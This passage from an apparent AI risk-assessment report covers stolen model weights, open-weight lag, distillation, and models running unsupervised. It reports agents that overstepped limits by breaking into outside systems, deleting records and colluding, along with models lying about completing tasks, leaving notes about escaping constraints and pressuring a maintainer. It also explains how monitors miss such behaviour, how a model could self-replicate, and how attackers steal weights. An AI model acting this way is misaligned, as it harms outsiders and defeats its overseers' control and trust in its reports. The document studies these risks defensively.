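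The SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, suggests how a stolen model might let hackers attack more organisations. As Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris, hackers believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in a software update that 18,000 organisations installed. They then broke further into only about 200 of them, with a person directing each intrusion. A model that could do that person's work would let the attackers break further into many more. The hackers may also have limited themselves to stay hidden, which they did for about 14 months, but a thief who wanted to cause damage would care less about staying hidden.

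A long failure of electricity and water across a large country could kill enough people to count as a catastrophe under any framework. It probably could not kill everyone, because engineers can repair machines, some regions would escape, and many people already live without a dependable grid. The most believable route to something worse is war. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI could make attacks harder to trace, so a government might retaliate against the wrong country. But the model would be only one cause among several, and even a nuclear war might leave survivors who could rebuild. Unless there is evidence that a model could interfere with nuclear command or early warning systems, assessors should treat this route as catastrophic but not existential.

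### Faster AI research by a rival

A state or large company could also use a stolen model to build better models. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. Each generation of models could then design the next, with people less and less able to check the work.

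This could lead to an existential disaster in two ways. The thief could lose control of the systems it builds, or keep control and gain a lead so large that no one could ever challenge it. Hendrycks and colleagues think any full-speed attempt would probably end in loss of control. They also fear that officials might accept a risk of ten per cent or more if the alternative seemed to be losing to a rival. These are judgements about something that has never happened, and nobody can safely test the later stages of the process.

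Only a thief with very large data centres could attempt this, which excludes criminals, terrorists and lone employees. The model would also have to be able to do most of the research. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate the research, so U is low on this route for a model like that. For stronger unreleased models, the developer's own experience is the best guide. If a model does most of the research at its developer, the assessor should assume it could do the same for a well-equipped thief.

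The developer could lose control of the same process too, but a theft adds another organisation that might try it, probably in secret and in a hurry. A company that thought it was well ahead might also cut its own safety work once it learned that a rival had its model.

### How long the extra danger lasts

A stolen model is most dangerous while nothing comparable is freely available. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its capability index, the gap was about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

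In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones on hacking by four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. It compared closed models with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 scored about the same as closed models released four months earlier, including Claude Opus 4.6. On the 32-step network attack, it scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

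On these figures, a thief's advantage would be gone within a year. Once anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its refusals, guarding the old weights does little to prevent misuse. Criminals already don't need to steal a model to carry out some attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per attack.

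The average of four months may be too low, however. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some of the private testers may have used degraded copies of the open models. Epoch AI's own October estimate for hacking was six to seven months.

A model's most dangerous abilities can also lag further behind the best models than its abilities do on average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 finished the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. On average, though, it reached only step 17, against 28.5 for the best American models.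 It did worse still on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, never gaining full control of the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20.

The published lags also start from a closed model's release, and a thief may take the model earlier:

period of extra danger ≈ time from theft to release + open-weight lag

If someone steals a model three months before release and open models match it six months after release, the thief has about nine months before open models catch up, less the time needed to get the stolen model running. If the developer never releases the model, developers of open models may take longer to match it because they can't study or copy its answers. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

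### Whether a few months are enough

Several kinds of harm would outlast the window. If a group released a pathogen in the second month, the pandemic would continue whatever models became available in the sixth. When Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model would soon be out of date, Nevo replied that a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after the company has built a better one.

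A stolen model could also expose secrets permanently. According to Daily Sabah, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said in December 2026 that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one. The Free Press Journal reports that the NSA also said adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If a stolen model could help break that encryption, a few months would be enough to read years of stored messages, and switching to better encryption afterwards would not make them private again.

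Theft also gives defenders less time. AISI describes the lag before everyone else has similar tools as a period in which defenders with access to the strongest closed models can find and repair weaknesses. A thief who gets the model on the first day can attack before those weaknesses are repaired. For hacking, the lost time is a better reason to guard the weights than any claim that the model will stay unique.

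At the current pace of research, there is less reason to think that stealing a model would give a thief a lasting lead. Nevo said in 2024 that a theft might advance the thief by years. By 2026, Chinese companies were building most of the leading open-weight models, so a stolen model would advance China by months in general ability, and by more in areas such as writing attacks on software. That would change if models could automate research. If progress became ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the old speed, and a rival might never catch up.

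### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also get part of a model's ability without obtaining the weights. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. Companies use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. In September 2026, US agencies including the NSA accused six China-based companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). China has rejected such allegations.

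Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes how Anthropic banned accounts and made its models summarise their reasoning before showing it, which gives copiers less to learn from. But developers can also buy records of ordinary customers' conversations with a model, which is much harder to stop. If a rival can get most of a model's general skill this way, strong protection for the weights does less to preserve a company's commercial lead.

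Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may copy dangerous skills much less well than general ones. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 is strong in general but weak at attacking software. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so few answers to them would have been available to copy. Someone who stole Claude Fable's weights could remove the refusals, run the model without the filters and generate as many of those answers as they liked.

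If that explanation is right, distillation strengthens the case for guarding weights against catastrophic misuse, because the filters protect the most dangerous skills only while the weights stay secret. But the explanation is still a guess, and writing attacks on software may be harder to learn than the tasks on which Kimi K3 did well. Testers could learn more by comparing Kimi K3 with the closed models on equally difficult tasks that the filters don't block. If it did just as badly on those tasks, the filters would not be the reason.

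Outsiders can't distil a model they can't use. If a company keeps a model entirely internal, theft is the main way for a rival to get its abilities, which makes the weights more valuable to steal.

### Whether states would deter one another

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that fear of sabotage would discourage states from trying to build AI far stronger than anyone else's. A state that built such an AI could use it to dominate other states, or could lose control of it and put them all in danger. Its rivals therefore have good reason to wreck the project first, by corrupting a training run, cutting power to a data centre or, in the extreme, bombing it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading powers.

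They apply this to weights too. In their view, developers should be able to stop well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated employees from stealing them, but should not try to defeat the world's most capable spy agencies. Doing so could take years, would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on, and could make escalation between states more likely. They worry about a rival superpower stealing a model, but think that publishing one able to help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse, because terrorists could then use it.

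If deterrence works, it lowers H for a rival state, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that it does nothing about other thieves. Theft also makes deterrence harder. Other governments can see a huge new data centre from space, but not whether an existing one is running a stolen model. The thief can also skip the long training run that its rivals might have sabotaged. Theft could itself start a conflict, since Hendrycks and colleagues rank it with covert attacks on training runs, above ordinary spying.

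If a state steals the model and guards its copy less well than the developer did, terrorists will find the model easier to steal. An assessor who treats theft by a state as tolerable therefore has to believe that the state will both use the model with restraint and keep it secure.

The advice to concentrate on terrorists and insiders is sensible for a model whose main danger is biological, but much riskier for one that could automate AI research. The most worrying thief would then be a state with large data centres. Nuclear deterrence has lasted for decades, but states have no comparable experience of deterring one another's AI projects.

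### Findings that should change the judgement

The most useful new evidence would be about U. The estimate of danger should rise if people with ordinary scientific training, using the newest model with its refusals removed, complete difficult laboratory steps that a similar group can't complete without it. For hacking, the estimate should rise if the model breaks into well-defended systems without guidance. Better scores on written tests should count for much less.

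Theft should be judged less dangerous if an open-weight model already does the same dangerous task about as reliably and cheaply. The two models must be compared on the hardest step towards harm, because Kimi K3 sometimes completed a whole simulated network attack but never gained full control in the browser test. The danger from a particular kind of attack should also be judged lower once defenders have used early access to fix most of the weaknesses the model can find. Other things being equal, theft should be judged more dangerous if the developer plans to keep the model internal, because a thief would have longer before anything similar became public.

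The danger also depends on who steals the model. If a smaller version of the model kept its dangerous skills and ran on a single ordinary computer, R would rise for terrorists and lone employees. If a rival state released an equally capable model, theft by that state would add little danger, but theft by anyone else could still be dangerous.

A high chance of mass deaths is not enough for an assessor to call the model a possible existential threat if stolen. For biology, the assessor would need evidence that the model can help experts create organisms unlike any that people have survived. For AI research, the assessor would need evidence that the model can do most of the work of building its successor, and that a plausible thief has enough computing power for that work.

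## Judging the danger if the model runs unsupervised

A thief decides what a stolen model is used for, but the danger from an unsupervised model depends on what it does with the task it already has, which systems it can reach and how long it takes somebody to notice what it is doing. It also depends heavily on where the model runs, because a data centre can run thousands of copies at once.

### What a data centre adds

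The number of copies depends on the chips. Take an invented model with two trillion weights at one byte each, or 2,000 gigabytes. If a chip holds 200 gigabytes, the weights alone fill ten chips, and an installation with room for the model's working data needs about 16. One installation can serve many agents at once, so the limit is speed:

agents at work = chips × (tokens per second from each chip ÷ tokens per second each agent uses)

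Suppose each chip produces 200 tokens a second and each agent uses 50. Every chip then supports four agents.

| Chips in use | Share of a 100,000-chip data centre | Agents at work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 (one installation) | 0.016% | 64 |
| 175 | 0.175% | 700 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 4,000 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 400,000 |

These assumptions are rough, and a real model could differ from them by a factor of ten in either direction. Even so, several hundred agents would need only a small part of a large data centre.

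Agents also work around the clock, so 4,000 of them work as many hours as 16,800 employees on 40-hour weeks, and they usually work faster. But this comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because they share the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes, whereas one of 16,800 people might spot what the others missed. Extra copies help most when a computer can check each attempt, as in a search for software flaws, and much less when the work needs judgement.

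A model that rarely misbehaves can still do so every day if enough copies of it are running. If one run in a thousand goes badly wrong, and 4,000 agents each finish one run a day, there will be about four bad runs a day. A tester who watched a hundred runs of the same model would probably see no bad runs.

A developer's data centre also contains the software and data for training new models, and models already do much of the work of developing them. Transformer reports that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power that goes to internal AI coding a hundredfold in six months. A model doing this work could damage its successors through small changes, such as altering a few experimental results or steering researchers towards dead ends. Transformer also cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI model left notes, apparently for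 later versions of itself, about escaping the company's constraints. There is no public evidence that a later model acted on them.

Training a much stronger model from scratch takes a large share of the data centre's chips for weeks, which staff would probably notice. Retraining an existing model takes far fewer chips. A small unauthorised operation could therefore change a model's behaviour long before it could build a more powerful one.

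### Three ways to lose supervision

| Situation | What the model can reach | What the developer can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An internal agent whose work nobody watches | The company's code, data and chips, within the agent's permissions | Shut it down once somebody notices |
| A copy on someone else's machines | Whatever the host provides, or the model can pay for or break into | Ask the host or the authorities to act |
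| Authorised use whose monitoring has failed | Whatever the user has allowed | Restore the monitoring and check the records |

An unsupervised internal agent starts with the most valuable access and doesn't have to pay for computing. Its activity also looks like the work around it. But the developer owns the machines and can switch them off.

A copy on outside machines is harder to stop but has to support itself. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, the 16-chip installation costs about $8,000 a week. Wiblin (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access, and was told to make as much money as possible. In four runs it made nothing. This result is somewhat reassuring about a copy that has to earn money honestly, but not about one that steals money or computing power, or one whose bills are paid by a thief.

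Failed monitoring is the most ordinary of these situations, and a developer may not know it has happened. According to The Next Web, contractors had 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models over eleven months while the filters against biological weapons were off. The contractors were doing authorised work, so the models were not running alone, but the gap lasted most of a year at a company that had made these filters central to its protection.

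Assessors should say how long they assume the model will run before anyone intervenes. "Unsupervised" could mean for a day or for a month, and a model that does no harm in a day may do some in a month.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Wiblin sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, as a detective would. A model needs all three to do serious harm on its own. Means are the abilities it would need. Motive is anything that would lead it to go beyond its limits. Opportunity is the access it has and any gaps in the controls on it.

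Here the assessor should assume that nobody is supervising the model, just as in the theft case they assume that the thief has the weights. The model therefore has the opportunity to cause harm, and the danger depends on whether it also has the means and motive.

A model could take over computers without permission simply to finish its work, even if it didn't hate people and wasn't conscious. According to Wiblin, developers train models to pursue success at a task aggressively, and extra computing power makes success more likely. Models also misreport their work. Wiblin cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the previous model.

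More deliberate misconduct has appeared in simulations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe agents that covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The researchers built high-stakes situations, so the results show that models can behave this way but not how often they would in ordinary work. Good behaviour in tests also deserves some doubt, because a model may act differently if it suspects it is being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts.

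The best evidence of whether a model has the means to carry out an unauthorised operation is how reliably it completes long tasks. Suppose the operation takes 200 steps and one serious mistake ends it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 13% chance of finishing. At 99.9%, the chance is 82%. A small gain in reliability can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

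METR concluded from its 2026 study of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI that models could start small unauthorised operations inside all four companies, but could not yet keep them hidden from a serious investigation. This is less reassuring when a model runs unsupervised, because mistakes that would expose it to alert staff may go unnoticed.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and OpenAI found out only afterwards that its own models were responsible.

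However, copies of a model don't always cooperate. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes an Anthropic experiment in which several Claude agents competed in a shared workspace and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival. An assessor shouldn't assume that copies will always act together, or count on them to restrain one another.

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents of its own, all during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

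- Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

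Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the Opus 4.6 case. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Dividing seven by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because that total includes many runs that were nothing like these exercises.

AISI's case is better for estimating a rate. In August the institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs in its hacking tests. That is about 8% of runs, with a plausible range of roughly 4% to 14%. In the most serious case, according to the Office of Rep. Casar, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get harmful code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing the project. The rate applies to a model with its hacking safeguards off and a hard attack to carry out, so we should not expect the same rate from a model sorting invoices.

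None of these incidents came near a catastrophe. All ended within a few days, so they are weak evidence of what the same models would do over a month.

### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to describing such events as models going rogue. In remarks about the OpenAI incident quoted by Common Dreams, she says this language leads to "groupthink". In her view, people mistake a faulty reward function (the rule that scores a model's behaviour) for independence, when the model was doing a task that people had assigned to it and given it the access to do. She adds that very few people understand the limits of isolated test environments or the tools that testers give models.

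Much of the evidence from Anthropic supports her. Each model was still trying to solve its exercise, and Anthropic found no other goals and no attempt to hide evidence. None of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. When researchers reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

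Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain this way. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Researchers reran the incident from various points and edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Other instances of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic also found that the model was reckless, meaning that it was willing to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

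Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. The wrong connection can't explain AISI's case either, since the institute had deliberately given the model internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

A model's motive matters less for containment than it seems. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute told his followers that "no one has to misuse an AI for the AI to cause harm". A company that loses its customers' data suffers the same harm even if the model was only optimising for a good score. Faulty rewards and badly configured systems are also common in data centres, so containment has to work despite them.

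Khlaaf's distinction does affect what developers should fix and how severely they should judge the model. If a bad test caused the harm, developers should repair the test as well as the model. A model that breaks rules only to complete its task may stop when the task ends, which makes it less dangerous than one that would carry on for its own purposes.

### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

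The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the fullest public attempt to work through this question. It covers misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, in Mythos 5 and the more capable but unreleased Model 2. Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe. In four of them, the model undermines the company's own research by underperforming on safety work in general, sabotaging specific parts of it, planting hidden weaknesses in code, or corrupting training data. In the other four, it escapes to outside computers, operates without authorisation inside the company, interferes with other AI developers, or interferes with governments.

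For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic in effect multiplies how likely it is by how much harm it would do and by the chance that safeguards fail to prevent the harm.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if present | Chance that safeguards fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Already observed | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, but only in some situations | Low expected harm, with both factors taken together | – | Low |
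| Unknown and severe across most situations | Very low | No claim that it would be low | Somewhat low |

Anthropic completes the argument by claiming that its list of routes is sufficient and that the risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

Anthropic's "low" rating in August 2026 assumes that the model is running at Anthropic, with the company's monitoring and other safeguards working. An assessor can't simply apply that rating to the unsupervised case, which removes those safeguards. The last column of the table then no longer applies, and the argument has to rest on the model being well behaved or not very capable.

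The safeguards column also depends heavily on how many attempts a harmful plan takes. Suppose monitoring covers 80% of a model's work and catches half of the bad actions it covers. Each attempt then has a 40% chance of being caught, and if the model makes ten independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is over 99%. An action that only has to work once, such as copying the weights to an outside computer, still has only a 40% chance of being caught. Anthropic therefore treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. The 99% figure also assumes that the attempts are independent, and monitoring will miss all ten if they go through the same gap.

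The claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities supports most of the others. Such capabilities would let a model deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to assess and control it. Anthropic has seen no severe, widespread misalignment in earlier models, and takes this as evidence that the new ones don't have it. This is evidence only if Anthropic would have noticed such misalignment. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company itself is concerned that models may understand their monitoring better than researchers believe.

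If this claim is wrong, several protections fail together. Suppose that testing, monitoring and later investigation each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss it one time in a thousand. But if there is a 5% chance that the model can defeat all three in the same way, the chance that all three miss it is about 5%, or fifty times as high. Anthropic faces the same problem when it combines four arguments to conclude that severe, widespread misalignment is "very unlikely". By its own account, two of them show only that it is "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion requires the arguments to be reasonably independent.

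The Mythos 5 incident exposed a weakness that the claim about covert capabilities doesn't cover. Anthropic later said that its checks before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It also found that its new offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. Yet Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to avoid oversight. The same bad reasoning that misleads a model can apparently mislead a monitor too. The company's live blocking monitors did catch the behaviour reliably.

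I would put the claim about the list of routes second among the weak points.

Anthropic argues that it has thought hard about how things could go wrong. That has some value, but it can't rule out that Anthropic missed something. In 2026, for example, an agent attacked unrelated companies during a test, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the eight routes.

### Why the rating rose

Anthropic wrote its first case of this kind as a pilot exercise and called the format uncharted territory. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) began with experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests. By August the company had put the claim about covert capabilities first, which makes it much easier to see that the argument depends on that claim.

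Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February. In its update on Mythos Preview, it kept that label but judged the risk higher than for earlier models. It had found the model willing to misbehave to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had actively tried to cover this up. In August it raised the rating to "low" and, according to Axios, cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security commentator's article on the report of the same name, notes that none of the company's ratings rose above "low".

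The change was reasonable, but Anthropic published the August rating before the fullest evidence was available. On 30 July, it had described its incidents as closer to operational failures, but it later withdrew that reading and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased. It had also not yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI's case when it published the rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

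The later findings weaken the claim that Anthropic's tests would reveal any misalignment worse than what is already known. They don't overturn the claim that the known misalignment does little harm, since the models kept to their tasks. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, an improvement on about 80% for Mythos 5. That rate is still far too high for a model that might run in thousands of copies.

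### From a harmful incident to an existential threat

The 2026 incidents show that some models can harm outsiders when nobody stops them. The case that a model could cause a catastrophe is also fairly strong. Agents have broken into real systems, hundreds of them have acted together, and Mythos Preview has completed a simulated attack on industrial controls. Nobody has seen one model do all of this against a real power or water network, but no public test has ruled it out. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, an assessor should treat a model that has these abilities and is as reckless as Mythos 5 as a possible catastrophic threat if it runs unsupervised for long.

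One way a model might become an existential threat is by escaping and spreading faster than people can remove it:

weekly growth = new installations per existing one − share that defenders remove

If each installation of the model sets up 0.2 new ones a week and defenders remove 30% of installations weekly, the total shrinks by 10% a week. If each sets up 0.5, the total grows by 20% a week and doubles in about four weeks. Ten installations would then become about 130,000 within a year and need two million chips. Long before then, the shortage of chips would slow the growth, and the missing computing power would be hard to overlook. People could also cut the electricity to data centres, though this would cause enormous disruption. A model that can escape is therefore an existential danger only if it also has some way to kill nearly everyone or to prevent people from ever regaining control.

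The danger is more likely to arise in the developer's own research. If models do most of the work of building their successors, and people rely on other models to check for faults, a fault in one generation could pass to the next. The company would supply the chips and permissions, so the model would not need to escape or raise money. By the time anyone recognised the fault, more capable models might be running much of the economy, and shutting them down might no longer be practical. Like the danger of theft by a rival state, this depends on models being able to do most of the research.

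Public evidence doesn't establish either route for any named model. Assessors should judge the danger to be greater if a model continues to pursue an aim after its task has ended, resists shutdown under realistic conditions, or keeps itself running on outside machines for weeks without human help. For the research route, the most worrying finding would be that models had altered the training of their successors in a consistent direction and that the developer's checks had missed it. A developer can test these checks by planting known faults in its own research code and measuring how many its staff and monitors find.

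## Choosing the security level

Once an assessor has judged what theft could lead to, the developer has to decide which attackers its security must stop. The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which defines five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a stronger type of attacker than the last.

### Attackers and methods of attack

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff at leading AI companies. With their help, it sorted attacks into five categories according to the people, time and money behind a single operation.

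| Category | People | Time | Budget up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amateur | One person with limited training | Several days | $1,000 |
| Professional opportunist | One capable hacker | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| Criminal group, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| Leading state, ordinary operation | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million |
| Leading state, top priority | 1,000 specialists | Several years | $1 billion |

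An insider has far less money and skill than a criminal group but already has access. The two are in the same category because stopping either takes about the same investment.

The study lists 38 methods of attack, or attack vectors, in nine groups. Four groups cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen login details, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing it. The other five cover attacks specific to AI software, eavesdropping and similar ways into closed networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people.

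RAND then combined the experts' views into an estimated chance of success for each of the 190 pairings of attacker and method. A RAND (2024) press release gives the example of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs machine-learning models. An amateur's estimated chance is less than 20%, while the most capable state's is more than 80%. For some other methods, the gap between attackers is much smaller.

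| Method | Amateur | Professional opportunist | Criminal group or insider | State, ordinary | State, top priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceiving staff | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding a badly protected copy of sensitive data | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
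| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

These figures describe an attack on an average technology company with only basic protection. Success means getting closer to the weights, so a thief may need several successes in a row. The figures are therefore not the chance that somebody steals the weights from OpenAI. However, each figure covers a single operation. If ten groups each have a 20% chance and act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%.

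The figures for states deserve the least confidence. The experts agreed much more about the three weaker categories of attacker, and many experts with national security experience said that most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

The estimates also date from 2024, and AI has since made some attacks cheaper. The Firefox attacks that GLM-5.3 produced cost about $1,000 each, the amateur's entire budget. Because the categories describe resources and skill, a criminal with a good model may now belong one category higher. An assessor who uses the 2024 figures should allow for this.

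### What each level requires

RAND generally placed each defence at the lowest security level whose attacker had more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the attack method that the defence blocks. It then adjusted the lists of defences with experts. Each level includes all the defences from the levels below it.

| Level | Should stop | Examples of what it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights, log who opens them, and require a second proof of identity at login |
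| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Keep weights only on servers, issue hardware security keys, hire outsiders to test the defences, and have security staff on call day and night |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Keep weights in a few central places, stop staff from reading them directly, require two people to approve sensitive code, and screen staff with access every six months |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading states | Cap outgoing data in hardware, decrypt weights only inside protected chips, ban phones nearby, and make changes to weight-access code wait a day |
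| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by leading states | Keep weights on an isolated network or in special tamper-proof devices, post armed guards, and let nobody work on the system alone |

In practice, SL2 and SL3 differ most in how they handle insiders. SL2 doesn't try to stop them, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. In Nevo's calculation, cutting the number of employees who can read the weights from 50 to 20 lowers the chance of a leak from 64% to 33%. SL3 lets up to 20 people take part in copying the weights and requires several people to approve each copy, so a dishonest employee should not be able to copy them alone.

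A developer can't make up for a gap in one area by spending more in another. RAND cites the theft of financial information on 110 million customers of the American retailer Target by attackers who got in through its heating and air-conditioning system. At SL3 a developer therefore has to check every supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material.

Some of the numbers in the 2024 lists may already be too lenient. Under SL3, a company has up to two days to install critical security fixes on staff devices and seven days on the systems that serve customers. Seven days is a long time to leave a system exposed if an attacker can use an AI model to turn a fix into an attack before users receive it.

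### The SL3 specification of 2026

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 specific security requirements, called controls, for the third level. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They address 31 highly feasible attack methods and are designed so that a company can introduce them in stages within 6 to 12 months. NIST has its own project to adapt the catalogue to AI systems.

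The new specification makes claims about SL3 easier to check. In 2024 RAND described its lists as a guide for security teams, not a standard, so two companies could both claim to be near SL3 and mean different things. The new specification lists 262 controls, so an assessor can ask each company which ones it has.

A company could satisfy the list on paper and still have its weights stolen. The 2024 study warned that a very prescriptive framework can draw attention away from what a particular organisation needs. An assessor should therefore also ask for the results of realistic attack tests. At SL3, RAND wants an elite outside team to run these tests with access to the system's design and code, and with employee login details so it can test what an insider could do.

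The 6 to 12 months also matter for planning, because open-weight models may catch up sooner. If a developer starts work on SL3 only when a model is finished, much of the period in which theft adds danger may pass before the protection is ready. The developer should therefore choose a level for the models it expects to have in a year or more.

### What SL4 and SL5 add

At SL4, the developer stops relying on software or ordinary hardware at the points where a failure would expose the weights. It uses confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that runs approved code, outputs only the model's answers, and prevents even administrators from reading the weights. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but in 2024 the technology for AI chips was not ready for everyday use and did not protect against physical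 attack. SL4 also calls for a security team of about 100 people, whereas SL3 calls for two dozen or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger.

SL4 will probably take longer to reach than SL3, because it may mean changing how data centres are built. It also requires auditing the code in every hardware component of the devices involved, and RAND saw network cards and AI chips as a particularly large gap.

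RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that parts of it could take years. The hardest problem is serving customers from a model that has to be almost completely isolated. RAND proposed a tamper-proof device that holds the weights and can answer requests but can't release the weights, though it knew of no such device. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still lists this device among the ten most important areas of AI security work.

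The SL5 Task Force is trying to shorten the wait. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by one of its two leaders, describes it as a group of about 40 people from across the industry. The group wants SL5 to be available to American AI companies within three years, and wants a company to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

That is only realistic if the slow work is already finished. The group's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) therefore begins with buildings, hardware and staff, which companies must plan years ahead. It contains 43 controls and is meant to protect against leading states by 2028 or 2029. A developer that expects to need SL5 has to make some decisions now, such as how to lay out a new data centre, even if it never switches to the full level.

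### Why the top level needs government help

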